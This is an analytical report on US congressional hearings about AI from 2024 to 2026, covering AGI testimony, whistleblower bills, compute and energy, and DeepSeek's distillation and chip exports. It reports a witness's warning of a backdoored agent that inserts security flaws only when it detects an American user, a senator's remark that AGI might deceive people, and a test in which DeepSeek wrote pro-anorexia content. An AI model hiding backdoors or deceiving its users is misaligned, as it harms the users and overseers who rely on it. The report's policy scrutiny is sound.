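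Josh Hawley had the clearest opening for a follow-up on AGI. He was well prepared on OpenAI, and asked Toner whether Altman had been accurate in assuring the Senate that the company tested every new system extensively, reading her the passage. Toner said one could fairly describe the company's work that way, but the real issue was how much testing was enough and who decided. Hawley then asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public. She answered that it depended on how fast its research progressed, and that she had "serious concerns" if the company's boldest predictions, which were about AGI, were right. Hawley said he was watching the time and next asked her about China.

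### The best and worst informed exchanges

Blackburn, who a year earlier had confused Spotify's recommendations with AI that writes songs, asked the most informed question about the technology. She distinguished "between systems that think and systems that can act", and asked Toner whether they carried different threats and whether the difference was relevant to AGI. Toner explained that developers could turn a chatbot into an agent by adding a little software. She said the agents of 2024 were basic, but the leading companies were all working on better ones, and one executive had imagined giving an AI system about $100,000 and getting back $1 million.

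Blackburn replied that Tennessee's hospitals and manufacturers saw great promise in AI and that the state's musicians needed protection from it. She had run over her time, so the fact that she didn't address the answer means little. An aide may have supplied the question, since Toner's research centre was about to publish a paper on the same distinction. It was still a good question, asked two years before AI agents broke into other organisations' computers.

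The least informed exchange was between John Kennedy and Harris. Kennedy asked whether provenance meant that "they should be told that it's a robot". Harris said that this was part of it, and described invisible watermarks, which are patterns hidden in images or text that software can detect. Kennedy asked how that helped consumers, then concluded, "All these are forms of notice." Unlike a notice, which informs the person looking at an image, a hidden watermark lets a website or an investigator identify the image later, even after someone has cropped out the label. Kennedy said that the American people did not understand what the witnesses were talking about, and admitted that "frankly, many times, neither do I."

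He deserves some credit for saying so, and his questions about licences and liability were sensible ones for a lawyer to ask. But in 2023 he had asked about AI killing everyone and requested a list of OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities, and he raised neither subject with the two former OpenAI insiders at this hearing.

Dick Durbin also apologised for his ignorance, calling himself a "liberal arts lawyer", but his question was better. He pointed out that the government had built the atom bomb itself, whereas private companies were building AI, and asked how officials could regulate an industry they understood less well than the companies did. His question was close to Toner's concern about the gap between insiders and everyone else. Mitchell suggested sending government experts into the companies under confidentiality agreements, and Harris wanted higher federal pay.

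### Why the senators asked so little about AGI

The hearing took place seven weeks before the presidential election. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, the same subcommittee had held a hearing on election deepfakes in April. Amy Klobuchar spent much of her time complaining that Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, was holding up her bills on the subject. Only two of the 26 questions were about elections, so the election explains her questions but not the hearing as a whole.

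Jurisdiction explains even less. According to a press release reposted by Public (2024), the subcommittee covers legal issues involving technology, which is broad enough for AGI, and it had already spent part of a July 2023 hearing on human extinction. Blumenthal and Hawley's framing of the session probably mattered more. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal had announced a hearing about protecting consumers and about experts' "firsthand experience in the industry", which encouraged questions about how companies behaved.

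Some senators were short of time because they were hurrying between votes and other hearings. But Blumenthal asked nine of his 11 questions in his second round, when Blackburn was the only colleague who interrupted, so he could have asked more about AGI. His opening statement shows that he knew the claim. He said in it that AGI might deceive people and hide facts from them, though he called one to three years "the latest prediction" when Toner had given it as the shortest estimate.

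Near the end, Blumenthal invited the witnesses to predict when AI would be as smart as people, adding that they did not have to answer. After Saunders gave his 10 percent estimate, Harris told Blumenthal that "the answer to that question might not be that important for you", since near-term and extreme dangers called for the same laws. Blumenthal agreed: "It isn't that important and it shouldn't be that important." He said abuses were already happening, and that he would not believe anyone who promised there were five or ten years to spare, because the consequences of being wrong were so disastrous.

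Harris's argument is partly sound. Toner had argued that uncertainty about when AGI would arrive was a reason to act now, and Blumenthal had understood her. Audits and licences would help with many kinds of AI whatever the date. But Harris's argument leaves out the work that only very capable systems require. Labels on deepfakes would not keep a foreign government from stealing a model, and a right to sue would be of little use if AI caused human extinction. The date also determines how quickly Congress would have to fund research on controlling such systems, or set up an agency able to judge them. Saunders had just proposed rules that take effect when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. He said companies needed to know the rules in advance because it would be hard to stop a release after they had spent billions of dollars on it.

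Blumenthal's comparisons also varied in how well they fit. He likened an AI disaster to a food company's outbreak of listeria, which forces a recall and becomes "a major marketing disaster". That makes a good case to executives for regulation, but the harm is far smaller than what Saunders had described. His other comparison, to laboratories that make viruses more lethal to learn how to fight them, was much closer. AI companies also build something they think may be dangerous, partly in the hope of learning to control it.

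Blumenthal had therefore understood the claim that AGI might be near and dangerous, but he accepted too easily that it made no difference to what Congress should do. The five senators who never raised AGI gave much less evidence of what they understood.

### The whistleblower proposals and what became of them

Senators learned most about a narrower problem, OpenAI's restrictions on what departing employees could say. Saunders told them that OpenAI had given every departing employee an agreement not to criticise the company or even mention the agreement, and that anyone who refused to sign would lose their equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that his former colleague Daniel Kokotajlo refused, risking nearly $2 million, before press coverage led OpenAI to back down. In June 2024, both men were among 13 current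 and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed an open letter asking companies to let staff report risks to their boards, regulators and the public.

Saunders wanted an official contact who understood the subject, and legal protection for people who report risks to society as well as crimes. Toner explained that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and few laws applied to AI development, so an employee who saw something dangerous might have no protection. Blumenthal immediately restated this correctly, saying that a failure to build safety features might not be illegal and so "may not be covered by a strict reading of whistleblower laws". His restatement is stronger evidence of understanding than Blackburn's question.

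In May 2025, Chuck Grassley, the Republican who had taken over the Judiciary Committee that year, introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists Hawley, Blackburn and Klobuchar, who had all questioned the witnesses, among its original sponsors, but not Blumenthal. MeriTalk reported that Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu would lead a companion bill in the House. The Senate bill protects people who report "AI security vulnerabilities" as well as violations of the law, which partly closes the gap that Toner described. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer, and a company that punished them might have to reinstate them and pay double their lost wages.

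*Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office, gave restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements as the reason for the bill. Saunders had made a similar argument. The hearing may have helped recruit sponsors, but the open letter had made the same case three months earlier.

The bill went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to its chair in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but Legisletter showed no further action by June 2026. Even if the bill passes, employees may struggle to use it. Mitchell had warned that companies can easily punish a whistleblower and give another reason for it. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company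 said the two events were unrelated, and outsiders have almost no way to check. California included whistleblower protections in its AI safety law, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

Congress moved faster on sexual deepfakes. At the hearing, Blumenthal had cited a survey in which one in ten young people said their friends or classmates had made such images of other children. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows selected bills, listed only the TAKE IT DOWN Act as enacted by August 2026. That May 2025 law targets intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones. Blumenthal had also told the witnesses that the text of his and Hawley's broader framework would be ready "very, very shortly". Rozen reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants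 to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) that, two years later, senators were still negotiating over whether AI companies should have to show that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm.

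## May 2025: compute, energy and chips at the Senate Commerce Committee

Sam Altman returned to the Senate to testify on 8 May 2025. Republicans now controlled the chamber, and Ted Cruz wanted to find ways for the United States to build AI faster than China. Altman testified with Lisa Su of AMD, which designs chips, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. All four witnesses recommended policies from which their companies stood to gain. Axios (2025) reported that the tone on Capitol Hill had "shifted dramatically" in favour of little or no regulation.

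### The supply chain behind a chatbot

AMD and Nvidia design AI chips but pay other companies to make them, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan. Factories print circuits onto silicon wafers, and other plants package and test the chips. A data centre operator then mounts the chips in racks, cools them and connects them so that thousands can work on one calculation. This takes a lot of electricity, usually from the grid. An AI company uses the chips to train a model, then uses similar chips to answer customers' requests, which is called inference.

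Intrator wrote in his statement to the Senate Commerce Committee that a cluster of 32,000 chips may need about 600 miles of fibre cable and 80,000 connections, and that one failed part can slow or ruin a training run. He added that such clusters typically achieve only 35 to 45 percent of their theoretical computing power.

Companies want larger clusters because, as Altman said in his statement, a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By that rule, each tenfold increase in resources brings an equal improvement. Intrator wrote that the compute needed for leading models had grown about 100,000 times in seven years, which would amount to five such improvements. Five more would take another 100,000-fold increase, unless better methods reduced the need. No senator asked about this relationship, although it explains why the witnesses wanted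 so many power plants.

Senators did ask about every link in the chain. The exchanges in the table come from the Tech Policy Press transcript.

| Link | What a senator said | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Eric Schmitt put China two to six months behind on language models and a couple of years behind on chips | Reasonable. Su agreed that the US led in chips but said people can do a lot without the best ones |
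| Fabrication | Bernie Moreno said AI was "not going to happen here" without top chips made in the US | Overstated. US companies already led using chips made mostly in Taiwan, though relying on Taiwan was a real risk |
| Data centre | Ben Ray Luján said data centres strain water supplies and bring few lasting jobs | Right about jobs, as Smith later acknowledged. Smith said Microsoft's cooling systems recycle almost all their water |
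| Power connection | John Fetterman cited a report that data centres could raise household electricity bills by as much as 20 percent | Plausible where demand outruns supply. Smith said Microsoft would pay for the grid improvements it needed |
| Training run | Brian Schatz said training data "really is intellectual property" and companies should pay for it | Partly right. Smith pointed out that copyright protects an author's expression but not the ideas |
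| Use by customers | Jerry Moran feared that rural areas without fast broadband would miss out | Partly right. ChatGPT needs a connection, but text uses little data because distant computers do the work |

Two senators seemed to understand the models themselves less well. Moreno thanked Altman for creating his platform on an "open basis", and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, praised Altman and Smith for an open approach to AI. But OpenAI kept the parameters of its leading models private. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, distinguished between open and closed models when he asked how much American leadership in both mattered, and Altman promised an open model that summer.

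### Electricity and permits

Budd said America could win or lose the race with China on energy. He thought permits took too long and was working on a bill under which large projects would meet fixed standards at the start instead of going through case-by-case review. Smith said Microsoft could usually get state and local permits in six to nine months, but a federal wetlands permit took 18 to 24. Intrator said the existing grid still had some spare capacity, but data centres would use it up.

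Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, was more optimistic and called energy one of America's comparative advantages over China. Smith agreed that the United States had huge resources but warned him never to underestimate China's ability to build power plants, "maybe more and faster than any other country". Sullivan then moved on to American investment in Chinese AI. Budd had the better grasp of the problem, because gas reserves don't help a data centre until someone builds a power plant and connects it.

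Moreno and the Massachusetts Democrat Ed Markey used almost the same figure to argue opposite cases. Moreno thought it outrageous that wind and solar made up 90 percent of new power generation in 2024. Markey said wind, solar and batteries made up 94 percent of new capacity, and wanted to keep the incentives for them. Capacity is the most a plant can produce at one moment. A solar farm produces nothing at night, so over a year it supplies much less electricity than a gas plant of the same capacity running constantly. Moreno was right to care about reliability, since data centres run day and night, but his figure was not evidence that the new wind and solar plants had made power scarcer. Smith told him the country needed a variety of sources.

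Cantwell said that data centres could soon take up to 12 percent of the country's electricity. Intrator testified that CoreWeave ran more than 250,000 chips on 360 megawatts, which works out to about 1,440 watts per chip, including each chip's share of other equipment. At that rate, the 400-megawatt site that Smith described in Wisconsin could run roughly 280,000 chips and would draw as much power as about 330,000 average American homes.

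Running at full power all year, the Wisconsin site would use about 3.5 terawatt-hours (400 megawatts × 8,760 hours). The United States uses roughly 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, so 12 percent would be enough for about 137 such sites. Data centres used 4.4 percent in 2023, equivalent to about 50. Cantwell was careful to say "up to" 12 percent, which was the top of the government's 2028 forecast of 6.7 to 12 percent. Reaching 12 percent would mean adding the equivalent of nearly 90 Wisconsin sites in five years, so a two-year wait for one permit is a serious obstacle.

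Luján asked how many engineers the companies had working to reduce energy use, and Smith did not know. Intrator said CoreWeave worked hard to get more computation out of each megawatt, but he described the aim as doing more computing with the available power. Greater efficiency may leave a data centre using as much electricity as before. Luján, who was short of time, then asked whether people needed fast, affordable internet.

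### Altman's claim about the cost of AI

Altman told Budd that the cost of AI would eventually "converge to the cost of energy". He expected robots to make chips and network equipment ever more cheaply, until electricity was the main expense left.

This was far from true in 2025. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and lasts five years, or $6,000 a year. At 1,440 watts and 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, it uses about $1,000 of electricity a year, or 14 percent of the combined cost. If robots cut the chip's price to $3,000, electricity would make up 63 percent. Altman's prediction makes sense if chip prices collapse, but they had not.

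Even then, the price of electricity would not alone determine the price of a chatbot's answer, because better models and chips can produce the same answer with less power. Altman's written statement said the price of using OpenAI's models had fallen about 150-fold between early 2023 and mid-2024, which is more than cheaper electricity could explain. Altman had also mentioned his work with Helion, a company trying to generate power from nuclear fusion. That work gave him an interest in persuading Congress to invest in energy. Budd's time was nearly up, and he thanked the chair without questioning the claim.

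### The rule on selling chips abroad

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had issued the "AI diffusion rule", which limited exports of advanced chips and of some models' parameters. Close allies faced few limits, a middle group of about 120 countries faced caps on how many chips they could buy, and China was largely shut out. President Trump had said he would rescind the rule, and Cruz and Cantwell had both opposed it.

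Cruz said the rule would have "handed over key markets to China". Smith supported this view by arguing that the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted would win the race, and that a government would not build essential services on American AI if it feared that a cap would cut off its supply. But he still wanted some controls. He would have let trusted companies export even the most advanced chips to secure data centres, provided that they kept the chips out of China and that the Chinese military could not use them remotely.

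Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, tested the theory with one of the best questions of the day, asking whether people in a country that built its data centres with American chips would then use American applications. Altman said the chips probably made that "marginally more likely". This was weak support for a main argument for exports, since a government could buy American chips and run Chinese software on them. Altman then gave a different reason for selling the chips, which was that foreign equipment might contain back doors. Kim moved on to how well American companies were developing applications.

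Cantwell suggested that Malaysia's government, for example, could certify that no chips went on to China. She saw that exports would need monitoring but did not ask how it would work. By late 2026, after the smuggling investigations that later hearings took up, working out how to monitor exports looked like the harder part of the problem.

Cruz returned to the subject near the end and was more careful than in his opening statement. He said that opposing the Biden rule did not mean opposing all restrictions, and noted that Nvidia wanted American chips everywhere while others wanted to hold back the best ones. He then asked each witness what should replace the rule. Altman wanted to train models in the United States and build data centres for inference abroad. Nobody pointed out that many chips can do both, so a foreign inference centre might also be able to train models.

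The witness list limited what senators could learn about exports. Su sold chips, Intrator and Smith ran data centres, and Altman was offering to help other governments build their own. Nobody on the panel defended the caps. A defender might have argued that a chip sold abroad is one an American company cannot use, and that the country with the most computing power has an advantage whatever brand of chip other countries buy.

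### Altman's change of position on licences

Cruz asked how harmful it would be to create a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." Two years earlier he had proposed an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. Fortune (2025) called his new testimony "worlds away" from the old, and Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) opened with the contrast.

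No senator confronted Altman with it at the hearing. Of the 22 present, only Amy Klobuchar had questioned him in May 2023. She asked whether he agreed with a risk-based approach to regulation, and he said he did. She then joked about his story of learning to program in his childhood attic: "did you figure that out in your attic?" Altman said it was "a more recent discovery". Klobuchar moved on to consumer education without mentioning licences. Markey quoted a recent statement of Altman's back to him, but it was about privacy rules.

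Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, came closest. He said that nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval, then asked whether Altman thought self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, but added that "as I've learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid of rules going too far. Schatz did not ask what he had learned. Altman then compared AI to air travel, where passengers trust that somebody has tested the plane. Schatz called it an excellent example, but neither of them mentioned that the government must certify an airliner before it carries passengers, which is a form of prior approval.

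Smith had used the same comparison in September 2023 to support licences for releasing powerful models. In May 2025 he warned against "pre-approval requirements", especially in the states, and nobody asked him about the change either. He did later say that the federal government should lead on "pre-release reviews".

Cruz also misdescribed the main example in his question, a California bill called SB 1047. He said it had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but California's legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it in 2024. He also said it would have created something like a motor vehicle department for AI models. The bill would have required companies training the most powerful models to publish safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, but they would not have needed the state's permission to release a model.

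Senators also meant different things by "standards". Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, should set them. She meant technical conventions such as HTTP, which lets any browser exchange data with any website. Cruz said that "standards" was often a code word for regulations. Smith told Cantwell that industry usually creates standards and NIST then adopts them, and she accepted the correction at once. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), which her office prepared, presents her question as being about NIST supporting the development of standards, so readers would not learn from it that she had been corrected.

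Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, asked whether other countries would write their own standards if America did not. Smith said this had already happened with privacy law, and Young called Smith's position "eminently reasonable". The Tech Policy Press transcript lists part of Young's turn under Cruz's name, which makes the chairman seem to contradict himself.

### AGI, jobs and safety

In his written statement, Altman said he was "now confident" that OpenAI would reach AGI during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. No senator mentioned this forecast. Altman reminded Cruz that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told the senator's first AI hearing in 2016 that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away. The licences he proposed in 2023 were meant for systems approaching AGI. By his own account, such systems were now much closer, and a senator who had compared his 2023 and 2025 statements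 could have asked why he now opposed approving models before release.

Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked, "What about the singularity?", using a term for the point at which AI starts improving itself so quickly that people can no longer predict what will happen. Altman said people used such words for the time when AI tools "start helping us to create next future iterations", and that it called for "humility and some caution". Fetterman then compared the witnesses to Thomas Edison and handed back to Cruz without asking how people would keep control of AI that was building its successors.

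Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, joked that with these executives in charge he would worry less about Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He then said, more seriously, that a "non-state actor" could win the race and "wield more power than anyone else". Given the electricity and chips required, such an actor would probably be a large company, and executives from some of the most likely candidates were testifying at the hearing. But Sheehy asked only how to attract investment to America.

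Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, reminded Altman of his private warning that AI might affect 70 percent of jobs or more. Altman replied that past societies had adapted to great changes in work, but that this change could happen faster. He thought the best preparation was to give people AI tools early. Peters said the aim should be for AI to enhance work, not displace it, but he didn't ask what would happen to people whose jobs disappeared faster than new ones appeared. Smith had earlier said that the industry was "indisputably" not trying to build machines that outperform people in all their jobs. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in very similar terms, but no senator asked Altman, who was at the same table, whether he agreed with Smith.

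John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked the most useful question about safety. After Smith described Microsoft's internal checks, Hickenlooper asked Altman whether voluntary tests by independent experts could help confirm a company's own results. Altman said outside testers were already "a critical part" of OpenAI's process. Hickenlooper did not ask what the company would do if those testers found a serious danger.

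Smith himself raised the risk of catastrophic misuse in his answer on exports, saying the rules should prevent anyone from using AI to create "the next pandemic" or a nuclear weapon. Cruz next asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year pause on comprehensive state AI laws.

### Did the committee ask about the right things?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, gave one of the harshest accounts of the session in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. He counted almost no mentions of catastrophic risk and none of human extinction, and concluded that Congress had "fully abrogated its job" of considering AI's dangers. He also thought senators were confused about the AI race, because they treated sales of American chips as a victory when, in his view, those sales gave away America's lead in computing power. He agreed with them about permits, electricity and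 the need to attract foreign talent.

The committee's focus on infrastructure was defensible, since it deals with commerce and had announced a hearing about removing "restraints on the AI supply chain". Power lines and chip factories take years to build, and they do much to determine who can train frontier models. Other observers judged the hearing more kindly. Carvao (2025), who disliked Cruz's rhetoric, saw "an increasing degree of maturity in the debate", and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought that members had together covered "the entire playbook of AI governance mechanisms".

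This is a good reason for the time spent on electricity but a weaker one for neglecting safety. NIST, which the committee oversees, housed the US AI Safety Institute, and Luján thanked OpenAI and Microsoft for working with it. Cruz had also brought up safety rules himself, attacking them for much of his opening statement. Senators heard at length what such rules might cost American companies but asked very little about the disasters the rules were meant to prevent.

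## DeepSeek, distillation and chip exports, 2025 to 2026

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a high-frequency trading firm, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration. Several witnesses compared the release to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. House members questioned witnesses about the company, which had built an impressive model with American chips, a month before the Senate Commerce Committee debated how freely to sell those chips. Over the next two years, members of Congress accused Chinese AI companies of copying American models, using chips they should not have had and collecting Americans' data. They said less about the possibility that DeepSeek's engineers had found cheaper ways to build AI.

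### What DeepSeek released

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek published R1's parameters, so anyone could download and run it. The company also released six smaller models and a paper on R1's training, and it offered R1 through a website and a phone app.

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a general model it had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to produce each word fragment, so it needs much less arithmetic than a model of the same size that uses all its parameters. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, which chips can process faster. To turn V3 into R1, it relied heavily on reinforcement learning with mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check.

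DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure left out salaries, earlier experiments and the later work on R1, but many people took it for the cost of the whole project. The Washington Times (2025) reported scepticism about some of DeepSeek's cost claims.

### How distillation works

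Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers and throws out any that a computer can show to be wrong. It then trains the student to predict the remaining answers, as in ordinary training, so the student learns to write what the teacher would have written.

A developer that owns the teacher model can also see the probability that model assigned to every other fragment. If the teacher assigns fragment *i* probability *q*ᵢ and the student assigns it *p*ᵢ, the penalty is −Σ *q*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. A customer using a rival's model usually sees little more than the text.

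In distillation, the student model never receives the teacher model's parameters, and its developer avoids much of the cost of creating the teacher's abilities. DeepSeek made its six smaller models by training open models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems that R1 helped answer. At a hypothetical five cents per answer, the whole set would cost about $40,000.

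Companies routinely distil their own models, but DeepSeek was accused of distilling OpenAI's. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' outputs to build competing models. Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had done this. But OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have bought the long chains of reasoning that R1 learned to produce. DeepSeek may have copied some abilities and developed others itself.

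### DeepSeek's app and the downloadable model

Questions typed into DeepSeek's app go to the company. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told a House Science subcommittee that DeepSeek's privacy policy allowed it to store users' questions, device information and internet addresses on servers in China. Someone who downloads R1 and runs it on their own computer need not send DeepSeek anything, because the download is essentially a file of numbers. At one byte per parameter, the file takes up about 671 gigabytes, and running the model requires an expensive server. Many businesses would therefore rent it from a cloud company, and the cloud company, rather than DeepSeek, would receive their questions.

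Running the model privately still leaves some dangers. At the April 2025 hearing, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned the subcommittee about back doors, according to Hendrix's transcript. For example, an AI agent might write good software until it detects that it is working for an American organisation, then start inserting security flaws. Fist said nobody could currently detect such a back door. A downloaded model also keeps any political slant it acquired in training.

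### What House members said in April 2025

The subcommittee met on 8 April under Jay Obernolte, who had led the House's AI task force. He said that DeepSeek gave the Chinese Communist Party "a backdoor to this sensitive information". That was a reasonable concern about the app but not about a privately run copy of the model. He blurred this distinction at first but evidently understood it, because later in the same statement he treated open-weight models as a separate issue. There he warned that China could come to control the world's AI infrastructure and that its models might have vulnerabilities.

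Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chaired the full committee, said that the R1 model had overtaken ChatGPT as the top free application in American app stores, though it was DeepSeek's app that had done so. But he also worried that products around the world might be built on DeepSeek's open-weight models and contain "hidden vulnerabilities". His warning was close to Fist's, and he gave it before Fist testified.

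Haley Stevens of Michigan, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, made a plainer mistake when she told a group of teenagers in the audience that the Chinese Communist Party had developed DeepSeek. DeepSeek is a private company, which can be subject to party pressure without being part of the party. Her prepared statement was more accurate, calling R1 "a Chinese developed model" (Stevens, 2025).

Members made three separate claims about how DeepSeek had succeeded. The table covers the opening statements of four leading members at this hearing and at one on 25 June, plus Raja Krishnamoorthi's questions in June.

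| Member | DeepSeek copied US models | It used restricted chips | It found real efficiencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte (April) | Yes, "reportedly" | Not mentioned | Played down its cost advantage |
| Babin (April) | Mentioned Chinese theft of US research in general | Yes, citing reports | Not mentioned |
| John Moolenaar (June) | Yes, stated as fact | Mentioned chip smuggling in general | Not mentioned |
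| Krishnamoorthi (June) | Not mentioned | Said it used Nvidia chips, without saying they were restricted | Not mentioned |

The meaning of Babin's claim about chips depends on when DeepSeek bought them. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 export rules, and the US government restricted it only in October 2023. DeepSeek could have bought H800s legally before then and still have been using "banned" chips when it trained V3. Legal purchases would mean that the original rule was too loose, while any use of smuggled chips would be a failure of enforcement.

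Obernolte was the only one of the four to discuss cost. He said that a new open-weight model from Google had reached 98 percent of R1's performance for 3 percent of the cost. The transcript has "Gemini three", but he almost certainly meant Gemma 3. Google had compared the two models' ratings on a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Gemma scored 1338, which is 98 percent of R1's 1363. A 25-point gap means that people would prefer R1's answer about 54 percent of the time, so the models were close, but "98 percent of the performance" has no clear meaning. The 3 percent apparently came from Google's estimate that Gemma could run on one chip while R1 needed 32. That estimate concerns the cost of running the models and is not evidence of how much DeepSeek spent training R1.

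Obernolte also saw a "silver lining" in the reports of distillation, because they suggested that Chinese AI still depended on American inventions. But Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that Chinese researchers had routinely won top prizes at AI conferences even five years earlier, and that DeepSeek's engineers had learned from high-speed trading how to get the most out of their computers. Witnesses warned against dismissing China's gains as imitation, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025).

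The three claims call for different responses. AI companies can look for customers who seem to be collecting answers to train their own models, and the government can enforce its chip rules better, but neither measure would stop DeepSeek from using a more efficient training method that it had already found and published. Zoe Lofgren of California, the full committee's senior Democrat, came closest to this point when she called export controls necessary but insufficient and argued for more research. She cited Andrew Barto, whose early work on reinforcement learning had received federal money, but did not make clear that reinforcement learning was central to R1.

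### The Select Committee and Krishnamoorthi's demonstration

Eight days after the hearing, the House Select Committee on China published a bipartisan report on DeepSeek. SiliconANGLE's *China's DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025) says the committee called the company a "profound threat" and accused it of sending Americans' data to China and training on data "unlawfully obtained" from American AI companies. The known facts did not establish that the data was obtained unlawfully. Breaking a company's terms of service is usually a contract matter, and courts had not settled who, if anyone, owns a chatbot's answers. In May, a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on AI and trade secrets, recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), but a company may struggle to claim that answers it sells to the public are trade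 secrets.

On 25 June the House Select Committee on the CCP questioned Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and two other witnesses. *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025) records a demonstration by Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat. His staff had asked Claude and DeepSeek to write a blog post promoting anorexia or bulimia as a healthy choice, and Claude refused while DeepSeek wrote the post.

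The demonstration was easy to follow and showed a real failure, but it was a single request. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a fair comparison would use many requests and repeat each one many times. Obernolte had cited better evidence in April, an evaluation in which DeepSeek's model was the worst of those tested at withholding information about biological weapons. Clark, who had studied DeepSeek's models but worked for a competitor, told Krishnamoorthi that the company tested them for agreement with party doctrine and did nothing more for safety.

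Krishnamoorthi then displayed the part of DeepSeek's privacy policy about servers in China and asked Clark whether the federal government should avoid "turning over its data", and Clark agreed that it should. The question supported a bill by Krishnamoorthi and Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the committee, to stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models. Krishnamoorthi had described DeepSeek's hosted service accurately, but his argument did not apply to agencies running the model on their own computers. Fist's warning about back doors would have been a better reason to ban both the hosted service and locally run copies.

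Krishnamoorthi's questions about chips were stronger. He showed that Nvidia's revenue had soared after the government restricted its sales to China, and asked Clark whether this was because companies like Anthropic wanted so many chips. Clark said the companies had underestimated their needs for two and a half years. Allen had testified that there were about five buyers for every chip Nvidia could supply, so it could sell most of the chips it withheld from China to someone else. Krishnamoorthi was therefore right to connect Nvidia's revenue with this demand, though Nvidia might have earned even more without the controls. He spent the rest of his turn on the behaviour of advanced AI, the main subject of another witness.

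By November 2026, House members were describing distillation more carefully. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that "much" of China's apparent progress rested on abilities extracted from American models. It also acknowledged that businesses liked the Chinese models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. It treated the use of these models inside American companies as a separate problem that was hard to track.

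### Do export controls slow China down?

Extra chips let a rival run more experiments and operate more AI agents at once, as well as train larger models. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in roughly 57 days. With 100,000 similar chips working together at perfect efficiency, the same run would take about 28 hours. In practice, the company would more likely train a much larger model, or test dozens of ideas in the time it once took to test one.

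Ability grows more slowly than the number of chips. Under the logarithmic rule that Altman gave the Senate Commerce Committee, doubling the compute brings only about 30 percent of the improvement that a tenfold increase would bring. This helps explain how DeepSeek could stay close to American companies that had many more chips. Chips still matter, because even a small lead may be valuable.

Allen thought the controls were working. He told the April hearing that DeepSeek's chief executive had named them as the company's biggest problem, ahead of money and talent. The world's largest AI computer at the time, with 200,000 Nvidia chips, was in Memphis, and Allen thought it plausible that without the controls it would have been in China. He blamed poor execution for the leaks in the controls. The Biden administration had disclosed in July 2024 that it planned to restrict a type of memory used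 in AI chips but did not act until December, which gave the Chinese company Huawei five months to stockpile it.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the same hearing that containment would not work and that the United States should concentrate on moving faster. Within two months of R1's release, Alibaba and Tencent had announced models that beat it, and the start-up Manus had launched an AI agent. Thomas Mahnken, a defence scholar who testified in June, took a middle position. He said controls on nuclear technology had worked fairly well because few people had the knowledge and the materials were easy to define, but he did not expect chip controls to be enough on their own.

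Thierer's examples show that Chinese companies built good models despite the controls, but not how much better those models would have been with unlimited chips, which is the comparison that matters. The companies' later behaviour supports Allen on this point. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) described them hurrying to find foreign capacity before a new American law could block their access. They would have had little reason to hurry if Chinese chips had met their needs. The controls have probably slowed China, though distillation reduces the benefit because a company short of compute can learn from models that its rivals paid to train.

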